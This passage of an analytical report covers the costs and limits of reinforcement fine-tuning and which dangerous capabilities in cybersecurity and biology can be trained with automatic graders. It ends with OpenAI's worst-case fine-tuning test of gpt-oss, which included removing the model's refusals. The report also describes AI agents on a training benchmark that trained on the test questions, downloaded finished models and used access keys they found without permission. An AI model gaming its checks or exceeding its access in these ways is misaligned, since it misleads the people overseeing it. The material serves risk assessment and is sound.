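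The prompts also can't be too easy or too hard for the model. For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training tasks. Several wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the success rate reaches about 70 percent, a developer might replace the task with a harder one. A few tasks with a success rate of zero can be worth including, since the model may learn to solve them later in training.

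A customer therefore has to collect more prompts than the training will use. In Koyluoglu's experiment, about half of the problems gave no signal. At that rate, a customer would need about 200 candidates to find 100 useful prompts, and would have to run the model on all of them first.

### What interactive tasks cost

The law firm from the earlier example already has its prompts and answers. A company that wants to train an agent to use office software also needs an environment, usually a copy of the software, where the agent can practice without affecting real customers. It then has to write tasks for that environment and create a way to check each result.

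SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that a replica of a website often costs about $20,000. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Most individual tasks cost $200 to $2,000, though rare ones reach $20,000. A replica of a simple website with 100 tasks would therefore cost $40,000 to $220,000. Exclusive rights to an environment or its tasks cost four or five times as much as shared ones.

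Part of the expense comes from making the checks hard to cheat. One founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations". Cheap replicas also tend to have bugs, which a researcher at an AI lab complained make many of them useless. Managing the people who write the tasks is also difficult, because the buyer has to make sure they have checked their work and haven't copied it from a language model.

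These are prices in the market that supplies AI labs, and some customers can avoid most of these costs. A programming task is relatively cheap to set up, since the environment can be an existing code repository and the grader can be its tests. A company that makes office software already has a working copy of it. Others can reuse public environments, such as the chemistry tasks from FutureHouse. Coding agents can probably also do more of the building now than they could at the time of the interviews, though someone still has to find the bugs in what they build.

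### A worked estimate

OpenAI charged $100 an hour for RFT on o4-mini, according to its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*. It did not charge for time spent waiting for a machine or checking the data for safety. If a second OpenAI model did the grading, the customer paid for its tokens separately. The guide's example of a successful run takes four hours and costs $400.

Microsoft automatically pauses an RFT job when training and grading have cost $5,000, which prevents surprise bills. The customer can then use the latest checkpoint or resume the job with no further limit on cost.

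Tinker charges by the token, which makes it easier to estimate a bill in advance. Suppose the law firm has 500 clauses, and the model goes through all of them ten times, with eight rollouts per clause each time. That makes 40,000 rollouts. If each clause comes with instructions that bring the prompt to 500 tokens, and the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, the cost is

$$\text{cost}=N\,\big[T_{\text{in}}(p_{\text{read}}+p_{\text{train}})+T_{\text{out}}(p_{\text{write}}+p_{\text{train}})\big]$$

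where $N$ is the number of rollouts, $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ are the tokens in the prompt and the response, and each $p$ is a price per token. The training price applies to both because the training step processes the whole rollout.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* lists Qwen3-8B at $0.195 per million tokens for reading, $0.60 for writing and $0.44 for training. The 40,000 rollouts contain 20 million prompt tokens and 80 million response tokens, so reading costs about $4, writing $48 and training $44, for a total of $96. The table applies the same calculation to other models, with no discount for repeated prompts.

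| Starting model | Parameters | Estimated cost of the law firm's run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | $96 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | $148 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | $872 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | $967 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | $5,320 |

GPT-OSS-120B costs less than the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B because it uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token. At the expensive end of the range, the firm could train Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, for little more than the amount at which Microsoft pauses a job. Beam (2026), another cloud company, reported that Tinker's charges for reading and writing would rise by about 50 percent in July 2026, but Thinking Machines Lab announced price cuts by October.

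Long tasks are far more expensive. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* puts the average transcript of an advanced training task at around 100,000 tokens. If the law firm's 40,000 rollouts were that long, training Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost about $228,000, or $456 per task, and training GPT-OSS-120B would cost about $12,700. These figures assume that the model writes every token, and they exclude the charge for rereading the transcript each time the model uses a tool. Mechanize, which sells training tasks, expected AI labs to soon spend a few thousand dollars on computing power for each task, so it argues that buying a badly made task to save a few hundred dollars would be a false economy.

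These estimates are for a single run that works the first time. A customer will usually need several runs to get the grader and settings right, though many of them can be short or use a smaller model.

### What published runs cost

Research runs are often much larger than the law firm's. For *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, with 512 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. That makes about 1.6 million rollouts, 41 times as many as in the law firm's run.

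Most papers report computing power in GPU-hours, the number of processors multiplied by the hours they run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) prices an hour on an H100, a common AI processor, at $2.50. The table uses that rate to estimate the cost of several published runs. The estimates are rough because the runs used different processors, and those used in the ScaleRL runs are newer and cost more to rent.

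| Run | Model size | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer and colleagues' puzzles | 4 billion | 20–48 | $50–$120 |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | 16,000 | $40,000 |
| ScaleRL on Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion used per token | 50,000 | $125,000 |
| ScaleRL on a smaller model | 8 billion | 100,000 | $250,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671 billion | 100,000 | $250,000 |

The figures for all but the first run come from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The total depends less on the model's size than on how long the researchers chose to train. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning produced a strong reasoning model with only 3.75 percent of the computing power used for its original training. That is well within the margin of more than a tenth that Buhl and colleagues allow in their illustrative safety case. This small amount was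 enough partly because DeepSeek was training a model that had not yet learned to reason at length. A customer who starts with a finished reasoning model will probably gain less from the same amount of training.

### How gains flatten

Spending twice as much on a run doesn't double the gain. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how scores rise during reinforcement learning, mostly on math problems. They found that the success rate on new problems of the same kind follows an S-shaped curve,

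$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $C$ is the computing power used so far, $R_0$ is the starting success rate and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computing power that produces half of the possible gain, and $B$ determines how steep the curve is.

For ScaleRL, the training recipe they recommend, $B$ is about 2. A run that has used $C_{\text{mid}}$ has made 50 percent of its possible gain. Doubling the computing power brings this to 80 percent, doubling it again to 94 percent, and a third doubling to 98 percent. The third doubling uses as much computing power as all the earlier training combined and adds only about 4 percent of the possible gain.

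Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

However, the ceiling depends on the combination of model, data and method. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Longer responses and larger batches also raised it. Switching to a larger model helped most, and Llama 4 Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the computing power. A customer whose scores have stopped rising may therefore gain more from changing the starting model than from further training.

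Cheng and colleagues found that it can be hard to tell whether a ceiling is near. They compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which every doubling of computing power adds the same number of points. Both curves usually fitted the scores from the first 200 training steps almost equally well. When they continued training to step 350, the scores of a model trained only on math stayed closer to the simpler curve, with little sign of leveling off, while those of a model trained on math and programming flattened. Predictions were also less reliable for programming and planning tests than for math.

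A developer who tests a model with a short training run may underestimate how much customers could improve it. If the score is still rising when the run ends, the result is only a lower bound on the possible gain. Even if the score has leveled off, a customer with a better method or more suitable prompts could still raise it further.

### What the services automate

A few years ago, a team that wanted to fine-tune a model this way had to find processors, connect them and restart training when a machine failed. Thinking Machines Lab now handles allocation, scheduling and recovery for Tinker's customers. On OpenAI's platform, a job that crashed returned to its last checkpoint, and the customer didn't pay for the lost work. Bedrock automates nearly everything except the choice of prompts and grader, and by February 2026 it also worked with GPT-OSS and Qwen models, according to AWS's *Amazon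 Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026).

Running a job is therefore easy, but getting a good result still takes judgment. Microsoft calls the grader "the primary driver of RFT success" and advises customers to spend a disproportionate amount of effort on it. Customers also have to choose suitable tasks, measure the starting model fairly, change one setting at a time and read enough of the model's answers to notice reward hacking. Small mistakes can be hard to see. If a grader looks for a field called "capital" but the field is named "reference_answer" in the data file, the job may still run but score the answers incorrectly.

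Reinforcement fine-tuning can make a model worse, as it did in one of Bauer and colleagues' runs. With 100 easy counting puzzles, the model's average score on the validation prompts peaked at 0.89 halfway through training and then fell to 0.59, and the finished model did worse on the test than the starting model. An attentive user could have avoided this by keeping the checkpoint from the peak.

Knowing the subject may be more useful than knowing machine learning. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said this about writing tasks, and said the same of skill at writing prompts. The law firm's best grader designer is probably a lawyer who has used language models a lot, with some help from a programmer.

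### AI agents that train models

AI agents can increasingly provide the machine learning expertise. Tinker's library of example projects includes instructions for coding agents, so a customer can ask an agent to adapt and run one of the projects.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests how well agents can do this without help. Each agent gets a target test, a small model that has had only its original training, and ten hours on one H100, which would cost about $25. It can use any training method. The models averaged 7.5 percent before the agents trained them. In March 2026 the best agent's models averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the versions that their developers had trained for general use. On one test of tool use, an agent raised a small Gemma model to 89 percent, above the developer's version. By November, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026), a system called Meta-Train had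 reached an average of 32.9 percent using GLM-5.2, from a family of open-weight models.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading the developer's finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Anyone who delegates the work to an agent therefore still has to check for reward hacking, because both the agent and the model it trains may exploit a weak test.

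TasteVal measures a more specific skill, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight research tasks, including some on fine-tuning, and gave each participant 40 hours of computing time on an H100. Participants described experiments in words and a separate coding agent carried them out, so that differences in programming ability would not affect the result. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

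Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach a comparable score. The size of its lead is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts, and the experts' salaries account for most of the difference. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

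These tasks suit AI agents well because each has a clear score and quick feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to be sure of this. Working without a known scoring method is closer to designing a grader, where the customer has to decide what to measure. Models were also worse than experts at judging whether an improvement was real. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied by chance.

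*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) found weaker evidence of good judgment when models had to choose experiments before seeing any results. Six leading models proposed and ranked 415 experiments based on seven recent papers. AI reviewers considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new. But the experiments the models ranked first were not clearly better than the ones they had written first.

Agents therefore help most once a customer has a reliable grader. They can then cheaply try different settings, starting models and sets of prompts, and use the score to see which worked. A person with little training experience can probably get much closer to an expert's result than they could a year ago. The agent's developer can still limit this use, as when both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused one of TasteVal's tasks. An open-weight agent may refuse too, but its user can train it not to.

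### Who faces which barrier

A hobbyist with $1,000 could pay for about ten runs of the law firm's size on Qwen3-8B, or one on Kimi K2.6, so computing power is no longer a serious obstacle for short tasks. If the task already has public problems and tests, as many programming tasks do, the hobbyist can start immediately with an agent's help. For almost any interactive task, the main barrier is the lack of an environment, because even a simple website replica costs 20 times the hobbyist's budget. The hobbyist also couldn't afford long rollouts on a large model.

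A start-up with $500,000 could spend $220,000 on a website replica and 200 tasks at $1,000 each. Ten passes through those tasks, with eight rollouts of 100,000 tokens per task in each pass, would cost about $91,000 on Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company could afford three such runs, which would leave some room for mistakes if it tested its grader on a smaller model first. Its main problem would be task quality. If many tasks had flawed checks, the company could spend most of its computing budget teaching the model to exploit them, and it might not have enough money left to replace those tasks.

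A state-backed group can pay for all of this. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, even the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed in its worst-case test of gpt-oss would cover several runs as large as R1-Zero's. It can also train on its own machines, hire experts to write tasks and repeat failed runs. The group is more likely to lack people with rare technical knowledge, and tasks whose results a computer can check, than money. Some results take weeks of laboratory work to confirm, so even a group with a very large budget cannot quickly get thousands of accurate scores for them.

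## Which dangerous tasks can be graded automatically

RFT needs many reliable scores that are easy to produce, so it should help most on tasks where software can check success and least on tasks where success can only be checked in the physical world. If so, a developer who argues that a model is unable to do dangerous tasks needs a wider safety margin for hacking than for laboratory work.

The strongest form of this claim is the "verifier's law" that AI researcher Jason Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify, and points out as evidence that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. Wei also notes that benchmarks that are hard to verify rarely become popular. This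 record therefore can't show how AI does on tasks that are hard to verify.

### What makes a task gradable

A grader needs an objective result to check. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no checking program with fixed verdicts can be perfectly accurate when an answer's acceptability depends on something missing from the prompt. For example, a program can't tell whether a suggested gift is good if the prompt doesn't describe the recipient. A task with many right answers can still be graded automatically. A program can check any solution to a scheduling puzzle, for instance.

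Checks also have to be fast and cheap. The law firm's training run in the earlier cost estimate had 40,000 rollouts. At one second per check, a single processor could score them all in about 11 hours. If each check took a day, a laboratory that could run 100 at once would need more than a year. Even software can be too slow. *RLVP* (2026) describes theorem-proving experiments in which expensive AI processors sat nearly idle while ordinary ones checked each step of a proof. Grading can also be expensive. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its largest model, 12.7 percent of it on grading.

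The model must be able to fail thousands of times without doing harm. Software can restore a practice computer after every attempt, but a failed intrusion into a real network may alert its owner, and a failed chemical reaction may injure someone.

Partial credit is easier to give for a faulty program than for an experiment that produces nothing, because the empty result often doesn't show which step went wrong.

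The table applies these properties to five fields. The last column is a rough judgment.

| Task | Objective result | Fast, cheap checks | Safe to repeat | Partial credit | Likely benefit from RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity exercises | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Large |
| Attacks on real networks | Usually | No | No | Rarely | Small, except through exercises |
| Short AI research tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Large |
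| Long AI research projects | Sometimes | No | Usually | Sometimes | Uncertain |
| Chemistry problems on paper | Often | Yes | Yes | Often | Large if the checks are accurate |
| Written biology questions | Often | Yes | Yes | Often | Moderate |
| Laboratory work in either science | Usually | No | No | Rarely | Small |
| Persuasion | No | Only with a model as the judge | Not on real people | Yes | Uncertain |

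### Training on security exercises

In capture-the-flag competitions, players solve hacking puzzles and prove it by finding a hidden piece of text, the flag. Such puzzles suit RFT because software can check the flag and reset the puzzle.

In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on computer-generated code-breaking puzzles. Afterwards, it solved 88 to 90 percent of the easy test puzzles at least once in eight attempts. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper's text gives a starting score of 35 percent, while its tables imply 10 percent. The lower figure matches the model's starting score on puzzles of all difficulties, so comparing it with the later score on easy puzzles would be unfair. The trained model was also unreliable, solving at best 24 percent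 of the puzzles in at least five of eight attempts.

The gain was much smaller on picoCTF, an outside set of 120 competition tasks. The best versions of the model solved 18 percent within eight attempts, up from 7 or 10 percent, and another version barely improved. Most of these tasks came with files that the agent couldn't process efficiently, so the results may understate the model's progress. When Muzsai and colleagues trained the model on harder puzzles, it succeeded too rarely to learn from them.

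In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent partly in a competition environment. The agent scored 15.0 percent on Cybench and 24.2 percent on AutoPenBench, two collections of hacking exercises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it on Cybench, and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat it on AutoPenBench. These comparisons don't show how much the training added.

Two studies from 2026 measure the contributions of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning separately. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a computer tries to gain full control of it. They tested the model on a research benchmark with 12 scenarios. Xiaomi trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to reproduce software flaws and tested it on an internal set of similar tasks.

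| Study | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normann and colleagues | 40.8 | 79.2 | 93.3 |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | 5.7 | 31.3 | 47.0 |

In both studies, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a stronger model's work produced a larger gain than reinforcement learning. But in the privilege-escalation test, reinforcement learning then cut failures from 25 in 120 attempts to eight. Training the final model cost an estimated $121. Claude Opus 4.7, a much larger general model, succeeded every time.

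The new skill was narrow. All eight failures involved the one type of weakness that the researchers had left out of training entirely, and the model succeeded in only two of ten attempts on that type. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma model succeeded in all ten without this training. Normann and colleagues suggest that their small model lacked the necessary knowledge, which RFT is poor at supplying.

The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model for security analysts. Reinforcement learning after SFT raised its score on one threat-analysis test by 9.7 points but lowered its score on a test of security knowledge by 2.4. Defenders also have plenty of tasks that can be graded automatically. *Minerva* (2026), for example, trains models to classify threats using standard labels, which a program can compare with the right answer.

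### How exercises differ from real attacks

A puzzle in a hacking competition has a solution, and finding the flag confirms that the player has solved it. Nobody is defending the system, and a failed attempt has no consequences. A real intruder has to choose a target, get in, avoid detection and decide when to give up, often without knowing whether a usable weakness exists.

Normann and colleagues' test begins after the intruder has an account. Because every machine in the test is vulnerable, they didn't measure whether the model would recognize a secure machine or falsely report a weakness. A model that assumes there is always a way in could do very well on this test but waste a lot of time, or attract attention, on a real network.

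Scores also vary widely between exercises. Xiaomi's largest model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 94.0 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, but only 17.8 on ExploitGym, which tests whether it can turn flaws into working attacks. A customer who greatly raised a model's score by training it on the first kind of task might improve its ability at the second much less.

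AI can be good at real security work despite this gap. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in Firefox in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, and AI agents found most of them, according to figures that Normann and colleagues cite. Those agents used strong general models. The studies of small models can't show how much a customer would gain by training one of the best open-weight models on exercises. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with about a trillion parameters, scored 80.2 on Xiaomi's internal security test, where its predecessor scored zero, but Xiaomi changed much more than the reinforcement learning between the two generations.

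### AI research, chemistry and persuasion

Short AI research tasks are about as easy to grade as security exercises, since a program can measure a model's accuracy or time a piece of code. Wei's main example of what good checking makes possible is Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes solutions to a problem, scores them and builds on the best. It has produced several mathematical and practical improvements. However, it searches for a solution to one problem at a time, whereas RFT customers usually want a skill that applies to new problems.

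Longer projects are expensive to score. At about $25 per attempt, scoring 40,000 attempts at PostTrainBench would cost about $1 million. The choice of research question is even harder to grade, because its value may take years to emerge. Xiaomi says reliable checks are difficult to design for scientific research. For open-ended fields like this, it instead trained specialist models on demonstrations, then distilled their abilities into its main model.

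FutureHouse's training of ether0 showed that chemistry tasks can be graded automatically, but the graders scored only written proposals. A proposal that looks correct may still fail in the laboratory, and making a substance also takes equipment and careful handling.

No argument persuades everyone. Whether an argument succeeds depends on what the listener already believes, which the prompt may not mention, so the proof about missing information applies. Testing arguments on thousands of people is slow, and it is unethical if the aim is to manipulate them. Grading with a model that predicts people's reactions is much cheaper, but training may then produce arguments that score well with the model without persuading people.

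Still, the predictions don't have to be perfect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also relies on predicted reactions, and it changes models' behavior effectively. The lack of an objective result therefore protects less against persuasive models than the verifiability argument implies.

### Biology

A grader can compare a model's answer to a written biology question with an expert's answer, just as it can compare labels for contract clauses. RFT could therefore make the model more reliable on questions it already sometimes answers correctly. But the score only measures agreement with the expert, not whether someone could carry out the answer in a laboratory.

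Checking whether lab instructions work means doing the experiment. Living material takes time to grow, and researchers often have to repeat an experiment because results vary. The outcome also depends on who does the work, which can cause grading errors that better instruments wouldn't remove. If a beginner follows correct instructions badly, the experiment fails and the instructions get a low score. An expert might correct a mistake in the instructions without mentioning it, which would give bad instructions a high score.

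The need for hands-on knowledge is a separate limit. Experienced laboratory workers learn to recognize when a sample looks wrong or a step needs adjusting, but they don't write all of this down. A model trained mostly on text misses much of this knowledge, and a grader that reads written answers can't supply it. Fine-tuning may still improve the model's ability to diagnose problems that experts have described in detail.

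How much this limit protects the public depends on who is using the model. Someone with years of laboratory training already has the practical skill and may need help only with planning or interpreting results, which are easier to grade in writing. A beginner needs help with the practical work as well. OpenAI evidently didn't think the cost of laboratory checks was enough protection, since its worst-case test of gpt-oss covered biology as well as cybersecurity.

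### Grading without a right answer

The most obvious objection to the verifiability argument is that rubric graders may allow training on tasks without an objective result. Pan and colleagues contrast model graders, which work on many kinds of task but have biases, with rule-based checks, which are narrower. The objection holds if a biased grader is good enough for training.

Xiaomi's experiments with its 9-billion-parameter model allow a rough comparison of four fields. Starting from the same SFT model, the company ran reinforcement learning separately in each field and tested each version on new tasks of the same kind.

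| Field | Grader during training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing software flaws | Fixed rules | 31.3 | 47.0 | 15.7 |
| Software engineering | Tests that run the code | 51.6 | 59.9 | 8.3 |
| Office and professional work | A rubric | 62.2 | 70.6 | 8.4 |
| Web design | Visual judgment | 64.0 | 72.4 | 8.4 |

Cybersecurity gained most, as the argument predicts. But office work and web design gained as much as software engineering, even though neither had an objective check. Reward hacking could explain some of those gains if the tests used graders similar to the ones used in training. It probably doesn't explain all of them, since the version trained on office work also gained 5.3 and 6.9 points on two public tests of professional work. The comparison is evidence against a simple version of Wei's law, but it isn't conclusive because it covers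 only four fields, each with different room for improvement.

Another approach scores only the structure of a model's reasoning and ignores the answer. *SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) favored closely connected steps over long, wandering chains. On four sets of math problems, this raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average from 64.5 to 72.2 percent, compared with 71.7 percent after training with the correct answers. On WildBench, a set of open-ended requests such as writing and planning, scores rose by about a third.

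The method probably brought out abilities the model already had, since a score for structure contains no information about chemistry, biology or any other subject. Qwen models also improved with random scores in earlier experiments. Developers still have reason for caution, because a customer may be able to strengthen a dangerous ability that is present but unreliable without checking whether any answer is correct.

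Customers can also use checks that catch mistakes but can't confirm success. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies such checks, using the example of a plan that must satisfy explicit constraints. A program can reject a plan that breaks one, but a plan that breaks none may still be bad. *RLVP* argues that automatic checks are generally better at detecting bad moves than at certifying progress. Training with these checks can remove obvious errors from a laboratory plan, but it can't show that the remaining plan works.

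### Simulators and automated laboratories

A simulator replaces a slow or dangerous test with a calculation, so the model can fail any number of times. But training then favors any answer the simulator scores too highly, such as the undesirable molecules that ether0 sometimes proposed.

Cybersecurity tasks are easier to grade automatically than biology tasks because a practice computer can run the same software as a real one, so an attack that works on the copy will often work on the original. A simulated cell leaves out most of what happens in a living one. The simulator's errors may be small on familiar problems and grow as training pushes the model being trained toward unusual answers.

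Automated laboratories avoid this by doing real experiments, but they are usually slow. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tests recipes for inorganic materials. In 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that it had tried about 350 recipes in 17 days. At that rate, it would need more than five years to score as many attempts as the law firm's run. Other chemists later disputed the laboratory's automated analysis of what it had made, so scores from robotic experiments may be inaccurate too.

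Small, similar experiments go much faster. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a project in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for producing a fluorescent protein without living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and the cost of making the protein fell by 40 percent. The number of mixtures is close to the law firm's 40,000 rollouts. But RFT needs new attempts from the model after each update to its weights, and six rounds are few compared with the 50 training steps in Microsoft's ThinkingBox run. GPT-5 could also use the results to plan the next round without changing its weights, which is a simpler way to benefit from a few rounds of experiments.

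Fast laboratories therefore weaken the argument when experiments fit on a standard plate and finish quickly, but not yet when the work takes weeks or requires many different techniques. The operator of a commercial laboratory can also check a customer's order for signs of misuse and refuse it, while a person who trains a model on security exercises at home doesn't need anyone's permission.

### Training on harmless skills

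A customer could also train the model on harmless tasks that require the same general skills as the dangerous one, such as finding errors in instructions, planning a series of steps and interpreting unexpected results. These harmless tasks are often easy to grade, and a provider that inspected the prompts would find nothing suspicious.

General reasoning transfers to some extent. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning on math alone improved a model at tasks outside math. A computer could also score most of those tasks, so the result is weak evidence of transfer to laboratory work.

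Gains from training on one kind of security task carry over unevenly to others. Muzsai and colleagues tested their puzzle-trained models on multiple-choice questions about cryptography. One version improved from 4 to 19 percent with eight attempts per question, while the other two hardly changed. But each question had at most eight options, so eight random guesses would include a correct answer at least about 66 percent of the time. Scores this low suggest that the models mostly failed to give a usable answer, and the improvement may have had little to do with cryptography. Normann and colleagues' model did poorly even on an unfamiliar weakness of the same general kind as those it had trained on.

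Training on harmless tasks is therefore an unreliable substitute for training on the dangerous task itself, particularly for small models that lack the relevant knowledge. It is more worrying with a large model that has this knowledge and makes mistakes mainly in reasoning. A customer could then improve the model's advice on a dangerous experiment without grading any such experiment, but would have to try the advice to find out whether it worked.

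## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity before publishing the model's weights. Biology scores rose substantially, while cybersecurity scores hardly changed. This is the opposite of what we would expect if RFT helps most where software can check the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of training malicious fine-tuning (MFT) and is the most direct published test of RFT on dangerous tasks.

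The contrast between the biology and cybersecurity results is weaker evidence against the verifiability argument than it seems. Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and using web search, and the cybersecurity tests could have missed some of the improvement that RFT usually brings.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI cannot recall an open-weight model after release, so it wanted to know beforehand whether someone could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b past the High capability threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without the model.

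Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled attacker with strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect training data on harmful tasks, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing power. This attacker could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on one. The budget is an assumption about the attacker, not a report of what OpenAI spent. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) leaves cost estimates for later.

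OpenAI then acted as the attacker, using the reinforcement learning software it uses for its own reasoning models. Few real attackers would have software this good. OpenAI relied mainly on RFT and tried SFT only briefly, for cybersecurity. It also removed the model's refusals. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker could do this without harming the model's other abilities.

The framework's third category covers a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI did no malicious fine-tuning in this category because gpt-oss was not close to the threshold and its original training already included many software and research tasks. That decision may have been right, but it left out a field in which short tasks are about as easy to grade as hacking exercises.

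### Biology

For the biology run, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while it worked on biology questions and written laboratory procedures, some of which contained deliberate errors. It then tested the model on four internal written tests. The table compares the trained model's results with those of human experts, most of them scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Trained gpt-oss |
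|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers to questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on things that specialists rarely write down | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Finding the error in a published laboratory procedure | 54%, with a median of 42% | Below the median |
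| TroubleshootingBench | The same for unpublished procedures that experts had used themselves | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below the experts |

The model scored below OpenAI's o3 on every test except Tacit Knowledge, where it was one point ahead. In OpenAI's model card, o3 ranks first on that test too. The paper and the card used slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and that difference could easily erase a one-point lead.

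SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the trained model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. In a wider assessment, which included manual attempts to get dangerous help from the model, SecureBio judged it less reliable and less thorough than o3.

Much of the improvement came from a change in the model's behavior rather than its ability. The released model scored about zero on the free-response test because it refused every question, so any version that answered would have shown a large gain. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser. Some of the browser's contribution came from training, since gpt-oss could already browse and OpenAI taught it to do so better, but the result doesn't show that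 the model learned much biology from a grader.

OpenAI aimed some of its new training data at finding errors in procedures, because early experiments showed that the model trailed experts most on this task, but the model still fell short. A result from the Tacit Knowledge test, which also includes troubleshooting questions, may help explain why. Wallace and colleagues had the model answer each question several times and took the most common answer. This usually helps when a model knows the answer but makes occasional slips, but it didn't help here. The model's remaining errors on that test were therefore probably consistent, perhaps because it lacked knowledge, which RFT is poor at supplying.

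### Cybersecurity

For the cybersecurity run, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from public competitions. The challenges included code-breaking, web attacks and analysis of compiled programs, and most were at high-school or college level. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web, although OpenAI blocked sites that contained solutions. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

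Training raised the score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error. The trained model scored three points below o3, according to OpenAI's model card.

The second test used five simulated computer networks, in which the model had to find weaknesses and combine them to reach a goal. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0 percent. The paper implies that models had some success with hints, but the model card reports that none solved any scenario even with hints.

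A score of zero for every model can't show whether training helped, because a model could get much better at the early stages of an attack and still never finish one. For its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, Meta gave the released gpt-oss-120b ten practice machines to break into, told it the intermediate steps, and supplied the result of any step it failed. The model broke into none of the machines but completed 42 percent of the steps on average.

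Wallace and colleagues also tried three alternatives to RFT, and none improved the score by more than four points.

- SFT on successful solutions from an internal model, an early version of o3. They also had gpt-oss rewrite these solutions in its own words, so that the examples would be closer to its usual style.
- Having the model propose several next steps at each point and choose the best.
- Giving the model more attempts at each challenge.

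To estimate how far more attempts could take an attacker, they fitted a curve to the results,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

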